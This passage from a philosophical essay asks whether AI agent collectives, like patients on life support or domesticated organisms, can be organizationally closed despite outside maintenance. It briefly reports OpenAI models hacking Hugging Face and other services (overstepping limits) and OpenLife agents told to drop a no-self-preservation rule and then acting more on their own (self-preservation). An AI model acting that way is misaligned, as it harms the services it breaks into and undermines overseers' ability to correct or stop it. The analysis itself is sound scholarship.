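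John Basl and Ronald Sandler also base an organism's good on its causal history, but they count selection by people as well as natural selection. Coyne (2019) sets out their argument in *The Ethics and Ontology of Synthetic Biology*. An organism's parts exist because of what similar parts did for its ancestors, which makes the organism goal-directed and gives it a good of its own. A made organism also has a good of its own, because its designers chose its parts for what they do. Basl and Sandler accept that the same is true of a car. By the same reasoning, a flower that came together by chance would have no good of its own, even if it were identical to an ordinary flower.

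Coyne rejects the conclusion about cars. Like Nicholson, he thinks a machine has no purposes of its own, whereas a bred animal organizes itself, even though farmers have influenced how it does so. He thinks a made organism is similar and has its own "proximate" interests in staying alive, even if its makers determined its ultimate ones. He also objects that natural selection is not a designer. This objection is weaker, because Basl and Sandler need selection only to explain why the parts are there, and it can do that without being a designer.

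On all three accounts, JCVI-syn3.0 would have interests or a good of its own. But this is not evidence that it is organizationally closed, since Basl and Sandler's account also applies to cars, and Holm's applies to flames.

### Dependence between other species

Many species depend on one another without human involvement. Aphids, for example, live on plant sap, which contains too little of several amino acids they need. Bacteria called *Buchnera*, which live inside special cells in the aphid's body, make these amino acids. Aphid mothers pass the bacteria to their offspring. *Buchnera* has lost so many genes that it cannot live outside aphids.

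Leafcutter ants grow a fungus in their nests. They feed it pieces of leaf and remove competing molds, and the fungus produces swollen tips that the ants eat. When a young queen leaves to start a colony, she carries some of the fungus in a pouch in her mouth. The fungus therefore relies on ants for food, protection and dispersal, much as maize relies on farmers. *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism* describes a similar relationship in which damselfish shelter tiny shrimps whose waste fertilizes the algae that the fish eat.

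Bich (2019), in *The problem of functional boundaries in prebiotic and inter-biological systems*, argues that such partnerships do not threaten closure, because a closed system determines only some of the conditions it needs to exist. When an insect and its bacteria exchange nutrients, each simply supplies the other.

Partners are more closely integrated when they control each other's internal processes. Bacteria in a biofilm, for example, can exchange enzymes as well as food. Bich also describes a parasite that enters a fish, cuts off the blood supply to the fish's tongue so that it falls off, and attaches itself to the stump as a replacement. He thinks organisms can form a larger integrated system in such ways while each remains closed. This view allows more than Montévil and Mossio's rule that only the largest closed set counts.

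Farmers mostly control a turkey's surroundings, although artificial insemination also affects what happens inside the hen. In Bich's terms, this may extend the hen's network of control to include a person, but it gives no reason to think that her organs have stopped maintaining one another.

Hernández and Vecchi (2019), in *The Interactive Construction of Biological Individuality Through Biotic Entrenchment*, examine when a partnership between organisms might itself be closed. They use "biotic entrenchment" to mean the process in which an organism takes in other organisms, or things they produce, and comes to rely on them as it develops. One of their examples is *Prochlorococcus*, an abundant ocean bacterium that lacks an enzyme for breaking down hydrogen peroxide. In a pure culture, peroxide can kill it within hours. In the sea, other microbes remove the peroxide, so it can do without the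 enzyme. Hernández and Vecchi conclude that *Prochlorococcus* is still closed, although it has lost one constraint. Its partnership with the other microbes is not closed, partly because they don't need *Prochlorococcus*.

Hernández and Vecchi reach a different conclusion about the green sea slug *Elysia chlorotica*. The slug eats algae and keeps their chloroplasts, the structures that carry out photosynthesis, alive inside its gut cells. It can then live for months without eating. Chloroplasts need a steady supply of replacement proteins, and Hernández and Vecchi think the slug makes some of these using genes its ancestors acquired from algae. If so, the slug and the chloroplasts maintain each other, and closure may belong more to the partnership than to either partner. They regard this as a matter of degree, using Montévil and Mossio's idea of a tendency to closure.

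The evidence that the slug has algal genes is disputed. A 2013 analysis of DNA from its eggs found no sign that algal genes had entered its inherited genome. If the slug only houses the chloroplasts and does not help repair them, the case for a closed partnership is much weaker.

### Keepers' purposes and choices

A turkey raised for meat can be closed, just as Symons's zebra can. One might object that domesticated organisms are artifacts because they serve their keepers' purposes, but serving those purposes doesn't rule out closure. Jardón Barbolla and Gutiérrez Navarro (2018), in *Continuidad y discontinuidad en la construcción de nicho*, argue that human purposes guide the selection of crops, and that these purposes include sustaining a particular way of life as well as getting bigger harvests. This may be an important difference between farming and natural selection.

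Closure doesn't depend on who chose an organism's traits, and keepers chose only some of the traits of domesticated organisms. Lord and colleagues cite evidence that cereal grains became larger because seedlings competed in cultivated fields, not because farmers selected plants for yield. Rice farming attracted the wild ancestors of chickens, and people took more than 500 years to start eating chickens regularly. Breeders did choose the turkey's broad breast. Their choice explains why the muscle is so large, but the turkey's blood supply and cells keep the muscle alive now. Breeding could destroy closure only by changing what the parts do for one another. A breeder might conceivably produce an animal whose organs no longer maintained one another and which survived only because machines did the organs' work, but a commercial turkey is nowhere near that condition.

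An organism's own traits can also bring it care. A plant with traits that people like is more likely to have its seeds sown. The archaeologist David Rindos, whom Spengler and colleagues quote, wrote that one might equally say "the plants chose humans to protect and disseminate them", though plants don't literally choose. Farmers also leave some weeds in the field by mistake, because the weeds have evolved to look so much like a crop. Rye probably began as a weed among other cereals and later became a crop.

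Outside maintenance therefore depends partly on the organism itself. People plant banana suckers because they want the sweet fruit, which no longer spreads seeds. On the 2011 account, the fruit might therefore have a function in continuing the lineage, even though this depends on a farmer's decision. That does not imply that the farmer is part of the banana plant, since the plant only supplies the farmer with food.

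A trait that leads people to care for a lineage does not always help the individual that has it. Farmers breed silk moths for their cocoons, but harvesting the silk usually involves killing the insect inside.

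## What keeps an AI collective running

Farmers feed silk moths and choose which ones breed, but each moth builds its own body. It is harder to say what the body of a group of AI agents would be. An agent is usually a language model plus a program that calls the model repeatedly. On each call, the program passes in instructions and notes, then carries out whatever action the model outputs. The model runs on chips in a data center, often alongside requests from thousands of unrelated users. An AI collective therefore needs many things, from electricity to a shared file of notes, and different people maintain them.

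### Nine layers

The table sorts these needs into nine layers. The failure times are rough, because data centers differ a great deal.

| Layer | Who makes it | Who repairs it | How soon it fails without care | Can the agents change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | Utilities, builders and equipment makers | Electricians and technicians | Minutes to days after an outage | Rarely |
| Chips | Chip designers and factories | Technicians, who replace faulty ones | Years for one chip, but hours until some chip in a large cluster fails | No, though AI helps design new ones |
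| Model weights | AI companies, by training | Operators, who keep spare copies | Probably years | Usually not |
| Serving software | Engineers, often with AI help | Engineers, plus automatic restarts | Days or less | They can propose fixes |
| Scheduling | Engineers, sometimes with AI help | Engineers | Hours to weeks | Sometimes |
| Accounts and payment | Banks, websites and the people who sign up | Mostly people | When the money or the login runs out | They can spend but seldom earn |
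| Instructions | Developers, users and agents | The same | No decay, but they go out of date | Often |
| Shared memory | Mostly the agents | Agents and clean-up programs | No decay, but it fills with clutter | Yes |
| Tools | Software companies, developers and agents | Whoever made them | Whenever a website or program changes | Only the ones they wrote |

If the electricity grid fails, batteries usually keep the servers running for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and the generators run until they are out of fuel. If the cooling fails, chips slow down or shut off within minutes. Since 2018, Google has let an AI control program adjust the cooling in some of its data centers, but people still repair the pumps.

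A single chip usually lasts for years, but a large cluster has so many that one is nearly always broken. While training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them from hardware faults. Automatic systems restarted the job almost every time, and only three interruptions needed major work by people. But restarting the job does not repair a broken chip, so a technician still has to do that.

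A model's weights, its numerical parameters, don't wear out with use, and agents that access a company's model over the internet ordinarily cannot change them.

The software that serves the model breaks much more often. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, analyzed 156 serious incidents at Microsoft between April and June 2025, nearly two a day. About 60 percent began in the engine that loads a model and answers requests, usually because a request took too long or the engine ran short of resources. Another 20 percent came from infrastructure, such as faulty machines and badly configured deployments. Nearly every incident affected only one endpoint, an address where customers reach a model. If nobody had fixed anything, the service would probably have lost its endpoints one by one rather than all at once.

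Automatic monitoring caught 74 percent of these incidents before customers reported them, but people did most of the repairs. Engineers changed code or settings in 44 cases and added capacity by hand in 15. Partly automated methods, which restarted machines or redirected traffic, resolved 21. In 75 cases the engineers only watched, typically because the fault went away without their help. In May, a quarter of the incidents lasted more than about 49 hours.

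An agent can also stop because it runs out of money, even if every machine is working. Model companies charge by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. *ClawCoin* (2026), a proposal for a currency for agents, describes an agent that cannot pay for tokens as offline for practical purposes. It writes the agent's finances as

Tₜ₊₁ = Tₜ + Rₜ − Kₜ

where T is the agent's money, R is its revenue in a given period and K is its running costs. The agent lasts as long as T stays above zero. The equation does not distinguish between money that the agent earned and money that somebody gave it.

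Instructions, memory and tools are mostly text and code, which don't wear out but can become outdated. A note about where to find a file is useless once somebody moves the file, and a script that reads a website may fail when the site's layout changes. Agents can often correct such notes and scripts themselves, and they do a larger share of this work than of any other part of their upkeep.

### AI systems that maintain AI infrastructure

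AI systems also work on the machines and software that run them. AlphaEvolve, an agent built on Google's Gemini models, searches for better algorithms by writing programs. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had found a new rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to Google's computers. The rule had been in use for more than a year and recovered, on average, 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

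A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) called the agent a core component of the company's infrastructure. Google now regularly uses it to help design its AI chips (TPUs) and has built one of its circuits into the next generation. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described this as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". In two days, the agent also found better rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory, which used to take people months, and it reduced unnecessary writes in a large Google database by 20 percent.

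Another Google system, LAVA, predicts how long each virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs a customer's job) will last. According to *Solving virtual machine puzzles* (Worah and Maas, 2025), LAVA keeps revising its predictions while the machines run, to pack them more tightly onto physical computers.

Most of these contributions improve the infrastructure rather than keep it going. If Google deleted AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, it would lose a little capacity but keep operating. The chip design is closer to maintenance, because new chips replace old ones. But the new chips don't maintain the old ones, just as a turkey's chicks don't maintain the hen. People and factories also still have to turn the design into chips.

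Handling outages is closer to repair in the ordinary sense. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk from March 2026, Anthropic reliability engineer Palcuie describes using the company's AI model, Claude, to investigate failures in the service that runs it. On New Year's Eve the service began returning errors, and within seconds Claude traced them to a fault in the code that processes images. It then found that about 200 accounts were each sending exactly 22 images and belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts created at a suspicious rate, and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have reported an ordinary bug and missed the fraud.

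Claude was much worse at diagnosing another kind of outage. To avoid reprocessing a whole conversation for every new word, the servers store intermediate results in a cache. If they lose the cache, they have to redo a lot of work, and the load suddenly doubles. Claude saw the extra load and said the service needed more servers, when the problem was the lost cache. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. He could write the correct answer into its instructions, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause in other situations.

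Palcuie says that Claude does not fix its own incidents, although he thinks this may change. Part of his job is to fix Claude when it is down and cannot help. Living things can face the same difficulty. A stopped heart cannot supply itself with the blood it needs to start again, but it is still part of a closed system while it beats.

Claude does more in a different part of the company, where it responds to failures in the system that builds and tests new code, according to Anthropic's *Claude on call*. Half the time, Claude gives its first analysis within about 14 minutes, and in its quickest reports it has identified the cause in 4 minutes or less. It often drafts a fix, which an engineer reviews, merges and deploys. Another agent can release some new features gradually and scale them back if problems arise, using an engineer's permissions.

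Claude also keeps a log of past incidents and reads it at the start of each new investigation. When a pattern recurs often enough, the team moves it into Claude's standing instructions. Claude's earlier work therefore shapes its later work through notes Claude helps maintain. But the page promotes a product and gives no figure for how often the first analysis is right.

AI systems in published research have even less authority. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, examined 22 systems that use language models to help run online services. Fourteen only advise people, six can investigate but not change anything, and two can make changes within strict limits. Neither has had a controlled test of whether it improves a live service. Zhao and colleagues classify each system by what researchers tested, and companies may let their own systems do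 more than their publications show.

### The OpenLife experiment

In all these cases, a company pays for the machines. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could pay for themselves. They gave six agents a budget and internet access, but no task except, in effect, to keep going.

The agents called sami and uro ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, liv and ne on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and me on GPT-5.4. The sixth, nyx, used Gemma 4 26B, a smaller model that ran locally. A seventh agent, kei, changed the code under human supervision and did not have to support itself. The published account covers about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026, when the experiment was still running.

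None of the models remembered anything from one session to the next. A program started each agent at intervals and gave it files describing its identity and how it should act. The agents could rewrite these files, so what an agent wrote in one session helped determine its behavior in the next. Other processes sorted the agent's memories, suggested things to do and wrote missing scripts. After about ten weeks, sami's memory held some 2,700 linked items. Masumori and colleagues call the rewriting of the files "a limited but operational self-reconstructive loop". It is probably the experiment's best example of an agent renewing something it depends on.

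Every call to a model cost money, and an agent whose budget ran out counted as dead. At first, the program woke sami every five minutes, even at night, and sami spent most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep until the researchers lengthened the interval. They later let the agents set it themselves.

The starting balance was 600 dollars, and the plan was to let the agents run until they had spent it. None of them earned enough to keep going, so from 9 May the researchers gave them an allowance of 15 dollars a day. Masumori and colleagues do not specify whether each of the six agents received this amount, for a total of 90 dollars a day, or whether they shared it, which would be 2.50 dollars each. They also do not specify whether the 600 dollars was for each agent.

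The only reported income came from a book. Around day 79, sami collected its essays into *Living AI: 20 Essays* and put it on sale, and on day 85 a stranger bought a copy for 5 dollars, a third of one day's allowance. In *ClawCoin*'s equation, nearly all of R came from the researchers.

Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. The agents' software was not yet good enough to support long, self-directed work, and agents have almost no way to earn money online. Websites require phone numbers and use puzzles meant to keep programs out. The agents were also much better at solving problems people gave them than at finding the problems whose solution would have helped them survive.

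The allowance was a form of supply. Earning a living is an odd test of closure, because a patient's organs maintain one another whether or not the patient can pay the hospital bill.

Besides paying, the researchers opened accounts for the agents, repaired failures and made changes that the agents asked for, but they didn't direct the agents' daily activities. One of the agents' own processes sent a person requests for anything it couldn't build. The twelve weeks therefore provide little evidence of how long the agents would have lasted with money but without repairs.

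The agents helped one another to some extent. One agent exposed a fraudulent marketplace for odd jobs and warned the rest. Conversation could prompt an inactive agent to act again, but it could also trap the agents in repetitive loops. Masumori and colleagues do not report removing one agent to see whether the others deteriorated, which would have directly tested whether the agents depended on one another.

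The most serious problem in interpreting the results is that the researchers rewrote the agents' instructions partway through. OpenLife uses OpenClaw, an existing agent platform. OpenClaw's standard instructions described each agent as a personal assistant with no goals of its own and told it not to seek self-preservation. In late April the researchers removed this wording and told the agents that they were artificial life. They also replaced "Assistant" and "User" with "Self" and "Other" in the agents' records of past conversations.

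Afterwards the agents did much more on their own initiative, measured by messages they sent when nobody had written to them in the previous 15 minutes. Masumori and colleagues think the new instructions plausibly caused much of this change, but say they cannot cleanly separate the instructions' effect from behavior that emerged by itself. An agent that acts to preserve itself after people have told it that it is alive may just be following that description.

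The experiment had other confounds. The researchers kept adding software while it ran, often at the agents' request, so there was no fixed system to compare with. The agents could also find out that they were part of an experiment on artificial life, and several discussed it. Masumori and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and write that "we claim neither closure nor autopoiesis".

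### An agent that pays for each cycle

Suzuki's *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) makes payment a formal condition for an agent to continue. The agent is a neural network with 416 weights, and its record is kept on Solana, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers check). A secret key generates the weights. In each cycle, the network takes an input and updates its state, and the ledger accepts the update only with a proof that the weights still match the key.

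In the early versions, a patron paid the agent's bills. Suzuki then gave the agent its own wallet, which the operator fills at the start. The protocol takes a fixed charge from the wallet every cycle and blocks further cycles unless the balance is above a minimum. In the longest run with this charge, the balance fell from 12,000,000 to 10,320,000 lamports (Solana's smallest unit) over 168 cycles, or 10,000 per cycle. The minimum was 10,000,000, so the agent could have paid for 32 more cycles. Suzuki also drained another agent's wallet below the minimum, and the protocol blocked its next cycle.

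This design measures whether an agent can pay and whether it is still the same agent, but leaves out nearly everything that would make the agent responsible for its own survival. The agent had no income, and the money was worthless test currency. The operator also paid the network's transaction fees, ran the computer that produced the proofs and held the key that approved the inputs, so the operator could halt the agent at any time.

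Each cycle costs money and nothing the agent does brings any in, so its activity can only bring its end closer. An organism's activity also uses up energy, but it renews the organism's parts. Suzuki acknowledges this limit and does not claim that the agent maintains itself. The design makes the agent an individual only in the sense that others can identify it and follow its history. A rule that stops the agent when its wallet is low is not the agent's own norm, because the designer imposed it.

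### Performance without human fixes

OpenLife and Suzuki's design measure survival in money. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) instead proposes measuring sustained performance. A system has "maintenance closure" if it keeps at least a fraction α of its original score for Y days without human fixes, while testers change its surroundings in controlled ways, such as by updating a software library or rearranging a website.

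The score is a weighted geometric mean of up to ten measures, including planning, memory and tool use, so a zero on any measure with nonzero weight makes the whole score zero. To reach the second level of Chojecki's scale, a system must keep at least 80% of its starting score (α = 0.8) for 7 days (Y = 7). A system that starts at 0.60, for example, would have to stay at or above 0.48 for the week. Chojecki illustrates the scale with synthetic experiments, so the thresholds are a proposal and not yet a finding about real systems.

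The measure is useful to someone deciding how long to leave a system unattended, but it is only loosely related to organizational closure. A sturdy program that never repairs anything could pass if the changes happened not to break it. A closed system could fail, as a patient in intensive care would because nurses and doctors intervene every day. The measure forbids only *human* fixes, so the agents would still pass if another company's AI system did all the repairs from outside. It also seems to cover only software, so technicians could presumably keep replacing chips throughout the week.

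A second test in the same proposal, for "expansion closure", comes closer to what is needed. A system must find and install a new kind of tool and get better at tasks that require it. Testers then remove the tool, and the improvement has to disappear. Chojecki uses this step to show that the tool caused the improvement. Testers could use the same method to check whether one part of a system keeps another going, by disabling the first part and watching whether the second runs down.

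### Pausing and retiring models

An operator can also stop a system whose machines are all working. OpenAI paused some of its AI training for two weeks after its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services in July 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). When OpenAI announced the pause in August, its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, were still on hold. Operators also retire models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they missed its warm manner, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. The model's manner had helped to keep it in use, much as the banana's sweet fruit leads people to plant more suckers. But OpenAI still made the decision, and it removed GPT-4o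 from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

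## Whether the comparison carries over to AI collectives

OpenAI could remove GPT-4o whenever it liked, but a hospital can also switch off a ventilator, and a farmer can stop feeding silk moths. The patient and the moths remain closed for as long as the help continues. That suggests an argument about AI collectives:

1. Patients on life support and domesticated organisms are closed, although they depend on outside maintenance.
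2. An operator's servers and engineers give an AI collective outside maintenance of the same kind.
3. Therefore depending on them does not stop an AI collective from being closed.

The conclusion only removes one objection to closure. It could be true even if no AI collective had ever been closed.

The second premise is the doubtful one. Electricity is a supply, like food, and a technician who replaces a faulty chip is doing repair, as a surgeon does. But an AI collective's dependence might differ from a patient's in at least five ways. Each difference matters to closure only if it gives a reason to think that the collective's parts don't maintain one another.

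### What remains inside

A patient's cells rebuild most of the patient's body, but agents don't rebuild their chips and ordinarily can't change the weights of the model they run on. The servers also carry out every computation the agents make, while a ventilator does only part of the body's work. In that respect the servers are more like the vat in Shewmon's thought experiment, which does nearly all the work of a missing body.

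*The Nature of Organization in Living Systems* defines a seed as the smallest collection of components from which a system can regenerate all the others, which helps make this difference more exact. A banana sucker is roughly a seed in this sense, since it can grow into a whole plant given soil, water and light. No collection of notes and scripts could regrow a data center. But if the servers and weights count as surroundings, like the banana's soil, a collective's seed might be quite small. One agent with a few pages of instructions and a record of old messages could perhaps rewrite the notes and tools that the others had lost.

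The same paper distinguishes resilient systems, which can always recover, from vulnerable ones, which can consume themselves until they can't recover. An AI collective that tidies its own files could easily be vulnerable, because an agent might delete a note that looks like clutter but holds the only instructions for restoring a lost file. Being vulnerable doesn't rule out closure, though, since a starving animal also breaks down its own muscle and is still closed while it does so.

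The 2015 definition sets no minimum for how much of itself a system must rebuild. The bacterium JCVI-syn3.0 gets most of its building blocks from a broth and is still closed. So the agents' inability to make chips doesn't rule out closure, but it does mean any closed set in an AI collective would leave out most of what the collective runs on.

### History

Most patients could once breathe for themselves, and silk moths descend from wild insects. No AI collective has ever kept its own servers running.

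But some babies are born with a rare disorder in which the brain fails to drive breathing during sleep, and they need a ventilator from their first days. Their organs maintain one another as anyone else's do. A critic could answer that their parents didn't need a ventilator, but that would make the claim about ancestry. Holm's imaginary cell Arto, made from nonliving chemicals, would then fail the test however well it maintained itself.

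History is still useful as evidence. Doctors can assume that a new patient's marrow makes blood cells because they already know how bodies work, but nobody has such background knowledge about AI collectives. Researchers would have to look for the dependences in each collective, and finding them in one would be weak evidence about the next.

### Precariousness and dormancy

Tissue decays, but a model's stored weights hardly do, and a company can leave them on a disk for years. This difference matters a great deal to enactive authors, who hold that cognition grows out of an organism's active dealings with its surroundings and require a living system to be precarious. Such a system constantly has to "buy time" against the tendencies of its own parts, as Di Paolo and Evan Thompson put it (quoted in Tomczyk 2024, *I Act Therefore I Live?*).

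Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Life as Plasmas*, turn this into a physical test. Their main example is dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas in which tiny grains arrange themselves into ordered structures. The structures fall apart as soon as the power goes off, whereas a researcher can pause a simulation of the same physics indefinitely. To measure the difference, they define

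R = h(passive) − h(driven)

where h is the rate at which a system's state becomes unpredictable, without power and with it. A structure that needs power to stay in order has a positive R. A hard drive keeps its data either way, so both rates are about zero and so is R.

Hinrichs and colleagues tested the measure on computer models of two patterns, a convection pattern driven by outside heat and a chemical pattern that maintains itself. They expected the chemical pattern to score higher, but its normalized R was −0.69, while the convection pattern's was +0.69. They concluded that they had measured how active the patterns were, and they do not claim to have measured a difference in closure. The laboratory plasmas that they prefer to software as a case also rely on outside supply. Hinrichs and colleagues acknowledge that outside equipment imposes the voltage and gas flow that these plasmas depend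 on.

Precariousness may not be a single property. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. They argue that each kind depends on which aspects of a system are hardwired and which are emergent and fall apart without ongoing maintenance. Their example is a glider, a small pattern that moves across the grid of the Game of Life, where each square turns on or off according to its neighbors. The game's rules are hardwired and don't depend on the glider to stay in force, but the glider is emergent, and one live square in the wrong place can destroy it. *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology* reports that researchers can work out the limits of such a pattern's survival from the pattern itself, without a designer setting them.

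An AI collective also combines parts that are fixed with parts that need upkeep. Its weights are effectively hardwired, but a script that reads a website may stop working next month unless somebody repairs it.

Being easy to pause, as software is, doesn't stop a system from being closed when it runs. If it did, some organisms wouldn't count as closed either. In 2005 researchers in Israel planted a date seed about 2,000 years old, and it grew into a palm. A frozen embryo does almost nothing until it thaws. One can describe its closure as lapsing and returning, or judge closure over a longer period that includes the thaw. Either way, the embryo counts as closed once it has thawed.

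The comparison with seeds and embryos only partly answers the objection. Once an embryo thaws, its proteins and membranes start to break down and its cells have to replace them, whereas a model's weights don't start to decay when a server starts. Because the agents never need to renew the weights, the weights can't belong to a closed set with the agents' files. A closed system can still rely on durable things, such as the proteins at the center of the eye's lens, which form before birth and last a lifetime without replacement. But the body made those proteins, and the agents did not train the model.

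Making the weights decay on purpose would not make an AI collective precarious in the way organisms are either. According to *Pregnant Agencies*, organisms are precarious mainly because they have to produce themselves while keeping themselves distinct from their surroundings, and too much of either would destroy the other. Decay is not the main reason, since everything far from equilibrium tends to decay. A server that slowly corrupted its own files would work less well, but it would not have to balance these two demands.

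Some software needs constant activity to keep its form. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* examines growing neural cellular automata, grids of cells that form a picture and regrow it after damage. The cells keep making small changes even when the picture looks still. Suppressing some of these changes made the picture worse at recovering from damage. But the cells follow a rule stored in a neural network, and the picture does nothing to maintain that network.

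### Habits in a body they did not build

Human habits also keep themselves going in a body they did not make. A person who whistles while washing up does so partly because they have done it before, and each time makes the next more likely. An AI collective's notes, instructions and tools might maintain one another in a similar way, with the servers and weights in place of the body.

Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, tested this idea on a simulated robot. As the robot moves, its controller stores records of what the sensors and motors are doing and how they are changing. When the robot later returns to a similar state, the records push its motors to change as they did before. Each record has a weight w that changes at the rate

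dw/dt = −1 + 10d

where d is 1 when the robot is exactly in the recorded state and drops quickly toward 0 as it moves away. A record therefore fades unless the robot comes back to it. With d at 1 for a tenth of the time and near 0 otherwise, gains and losses balance. By the model's formula for influence, a record that the robot never revisits loses about 85 percent of its original influence in 1,000 units of time.

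In one experiment, a separate program steered the robot toward a light for 100 units of time before the controller took over. Egbert and Barandiaran moved the robot to a random place every 50 units, but it kept approaching the light for longer than its records would have stayed effective if it had not revisited them. In another experiment, the controller started with 5,000 random records and no training, and the robot settled into a few repeated movements, such as circling the light in a square with rounded corners. Some other habits drifted until a different habit replaced them. A pattern can therefore maintain itself whether an outsider imposed it or it arose by chance, which is another reason not to give history much weight.

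Egbert and Barandiaran don't apply the 2015 definition, but the records seem to fit it. Suppose records A and B lie on the same loop of movement. A steers the robot toward the state that refreshes B, and B steers it back toward the state that refreshes A. While each record steers, its influence changes by only about 1 percent per unit of time. So A and B look like constraints that depend on each other, although neither helps maintain the robot's wheels.

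The model can show only a limited amount about AI collectives. It contains no thermodynamics, and its records fade only because the researchers wrote a rule that makes them fade. Egbert and Barandiaran also leave open whether autonomy requires a network of habits or just one. But many enactive authors accept that a habit can be a unit of its own. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* compares the habit's place in cognitive life to the cell's place in biology, and *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* treats habits as a source of norms that do not come from metabolism. These authors would find it hard to object to closure merely because it occurs above the hardware. They could still object that a person's habits, unlike an AI collective's files, belong to a living body.

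### Control

The operator of an AI collective can rewrite every file, change the model and restore last week's version of the whole system, whereas a nurse has no comparable power over a patient. Biologists come closer, since they rewrote the genome of JCVI-syn3.0, and the cell was closed afterwards. Such a power also doesn't affect closure if nobody uses it.

An operator's control matters more when the operator uses it all the time. Suppose a program replaces the agents' notes every night with a clean copy that engineers keep up to date. Any corrections the agents made during the day would be overwritten. The operator would have taken over maintaining the notes, much as technicians might take over the repairs that two robot arms make to each other.

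Agents in many AI systems have little to maintain. *Agentic Hives* (2026) describes four popular frameworks for running groups of agents (AutoGen, CrewAI, MetaGPT and Swarm) in which a designer fixes the number of agents and their roles in advance. If only the designer can change a role, the role instruction is an outside constraint, however much it affects what the agents do.

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) proposes dividing control into three rings. Only people may change the innermost ring, which includes the system's mission and values. In the middle ring, which covers matters such as metrics and audits, the system makes proposals for people to approve. In the outer ring, the system sets its own coordination rules, such as batch sizes. The paper gives a practical reason for keeping limits: agents with nearly total autonomy scored 0.503 for quality, while a protocol with more limits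 scored 0.724 in a pilot.

Such a system would be partly under the operator's control. If people alone maintained the mission, it could not belong to a closed set, but the coordination rules could if agents renewed them with the help of other parts of the system. The work in the middle ring would be shared, which the 2015 definition allows as long as the agents' part makes a difference.

### Five agents and their files

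An invented example shows how the definition would apply. Five agents run a website that lists ferry times for a group of islands. They keep role instructions, scripts that read the timetables, and a shared memory with notes on where each ferry company posts its timetable. An operator runs the servers and stores the model's weights. Only the agents' files last from one run of the model to the next.

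| Constraint | What goes wrong without upkeep | What helps to maintain it inside | What helps to maintain it outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | Notes go out of date | Instructions tell an agent to check notes; a script finds broken links | Servers and weights |
| Role instructions | They assign work on ferry companies that have closed | Agents revise them using notes of past mistakes | Servers and weights |
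| Tool library | Scripts fail when websites change | Notes describe the new layouts; instructions assign the repairs | Servers and weights |
| Model weights | Copies get lost or damaged | Nothing | Operator |
| Servers | Parts wear out | Nothing | Operator |

If the table's entries are correct, the memory, instructions and tools are closed under the 2015 definition. Each depends directly on at least one of the other two and supports at least one of them. The three files also can't be divided into two closed sets, because each set would need at least two members.

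If we delete the operator but leave the other arrows as they were, the three kinds of files still support one another, so the software set is closed. The larger set, which also includes the weights and servers, is not closed, because the weights and servers support everything else but nothing left in the set maintains them.

Whether the software is closed depends heavily on what the agents may change. If the operator writes the role instructions and the agents can't edit them, the memory and the tools can still form a closed pair that excludes the instructions. If the operator also maintains all the tools, only the memory remains, and it has no other constraint inside the system to depend on. A group of agents that only adds to a shared notebook is therefore not closed.

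The closed set could also grow. If one agent used the shared memory to diagnose faults in the serving software and write the fixes, that software could join the set, even if an engineer approved every fix. The chips would remain outside until something in the system helped to make or repair them.

### Whether a file is a constraint

The example assumes that a note or an instruction can be a constraint. An instruction seems to be a constraint on the model run that reads it, because the model's answer would have been different without it and reading it doesn't use it up. The instruction does nothing without a model to read it, but Montévil and Mossio count messenger RNA as a constraint even though it does nothing without a ribosome.

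OpenLife provides some evidence that files can make a lasting difference. Masumori and colleagues measured how easily they could tell the six agents apart by the content of their unprompted writing. The agents were hard to tell apart in early April and much easier by mid-May, and the difference then stayed well above its starting level. Differences between the underlying models can't easily explain a change over time, and two pairs of agents shared a model. The agents' separate memories and identity files are a likelier cause, although the researchers were also changing the software at the time. In conversation with one another, the agents remained hard to tell apart.

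Role instructions may matter less. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* argues that a language model can switch roles freely to suit the task, so assigning it a fixed role copies a human limitation. If an agent would do the same work without its role instruction, the instruction isn't a constraint on that work.

Some made-up numbers show how to test this for the ferry website. Suppose a tenth of the correct notes go out of date each week and the website needs at least 60 percent of its notes to be correct. With an instruction to check the notes, the agents correct half of the outdated ones each week. The share of correct notes, c, settles where losses equal repairs:

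0.1c = 0.5(1 − c), so c ≈ 83%

If the agents correct only a twentieth of the outdated notes once the instruction is removed, c falls to about 33 percent and the website fails, so the memory depends on the instruction. But a more capable model might correct a quarter of them without being told to. Then c would settle at about 71 percent and the memory would not depend on the instruction. Better models could therefore make a collective less closed, because correction would depend on the weights instead of the files.

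It is harder to decide whether going out of date counts as decay. An enzyme stops working because it falls apart, but agents who follow an outdated note go to the wrong page even though the note itself hasn't changed. Antibodies against last year's flu may likewise be in perfect condition but fit this year's virus badly, so the body has to make new ones. That seems to be a real kind of maintenance. But a body would need to renew its proteins even if nothing around it changed, while the ferry notes would then stay correct forever. The files depend on one another because the world outside changes, which makes them much less precarious than tissue.

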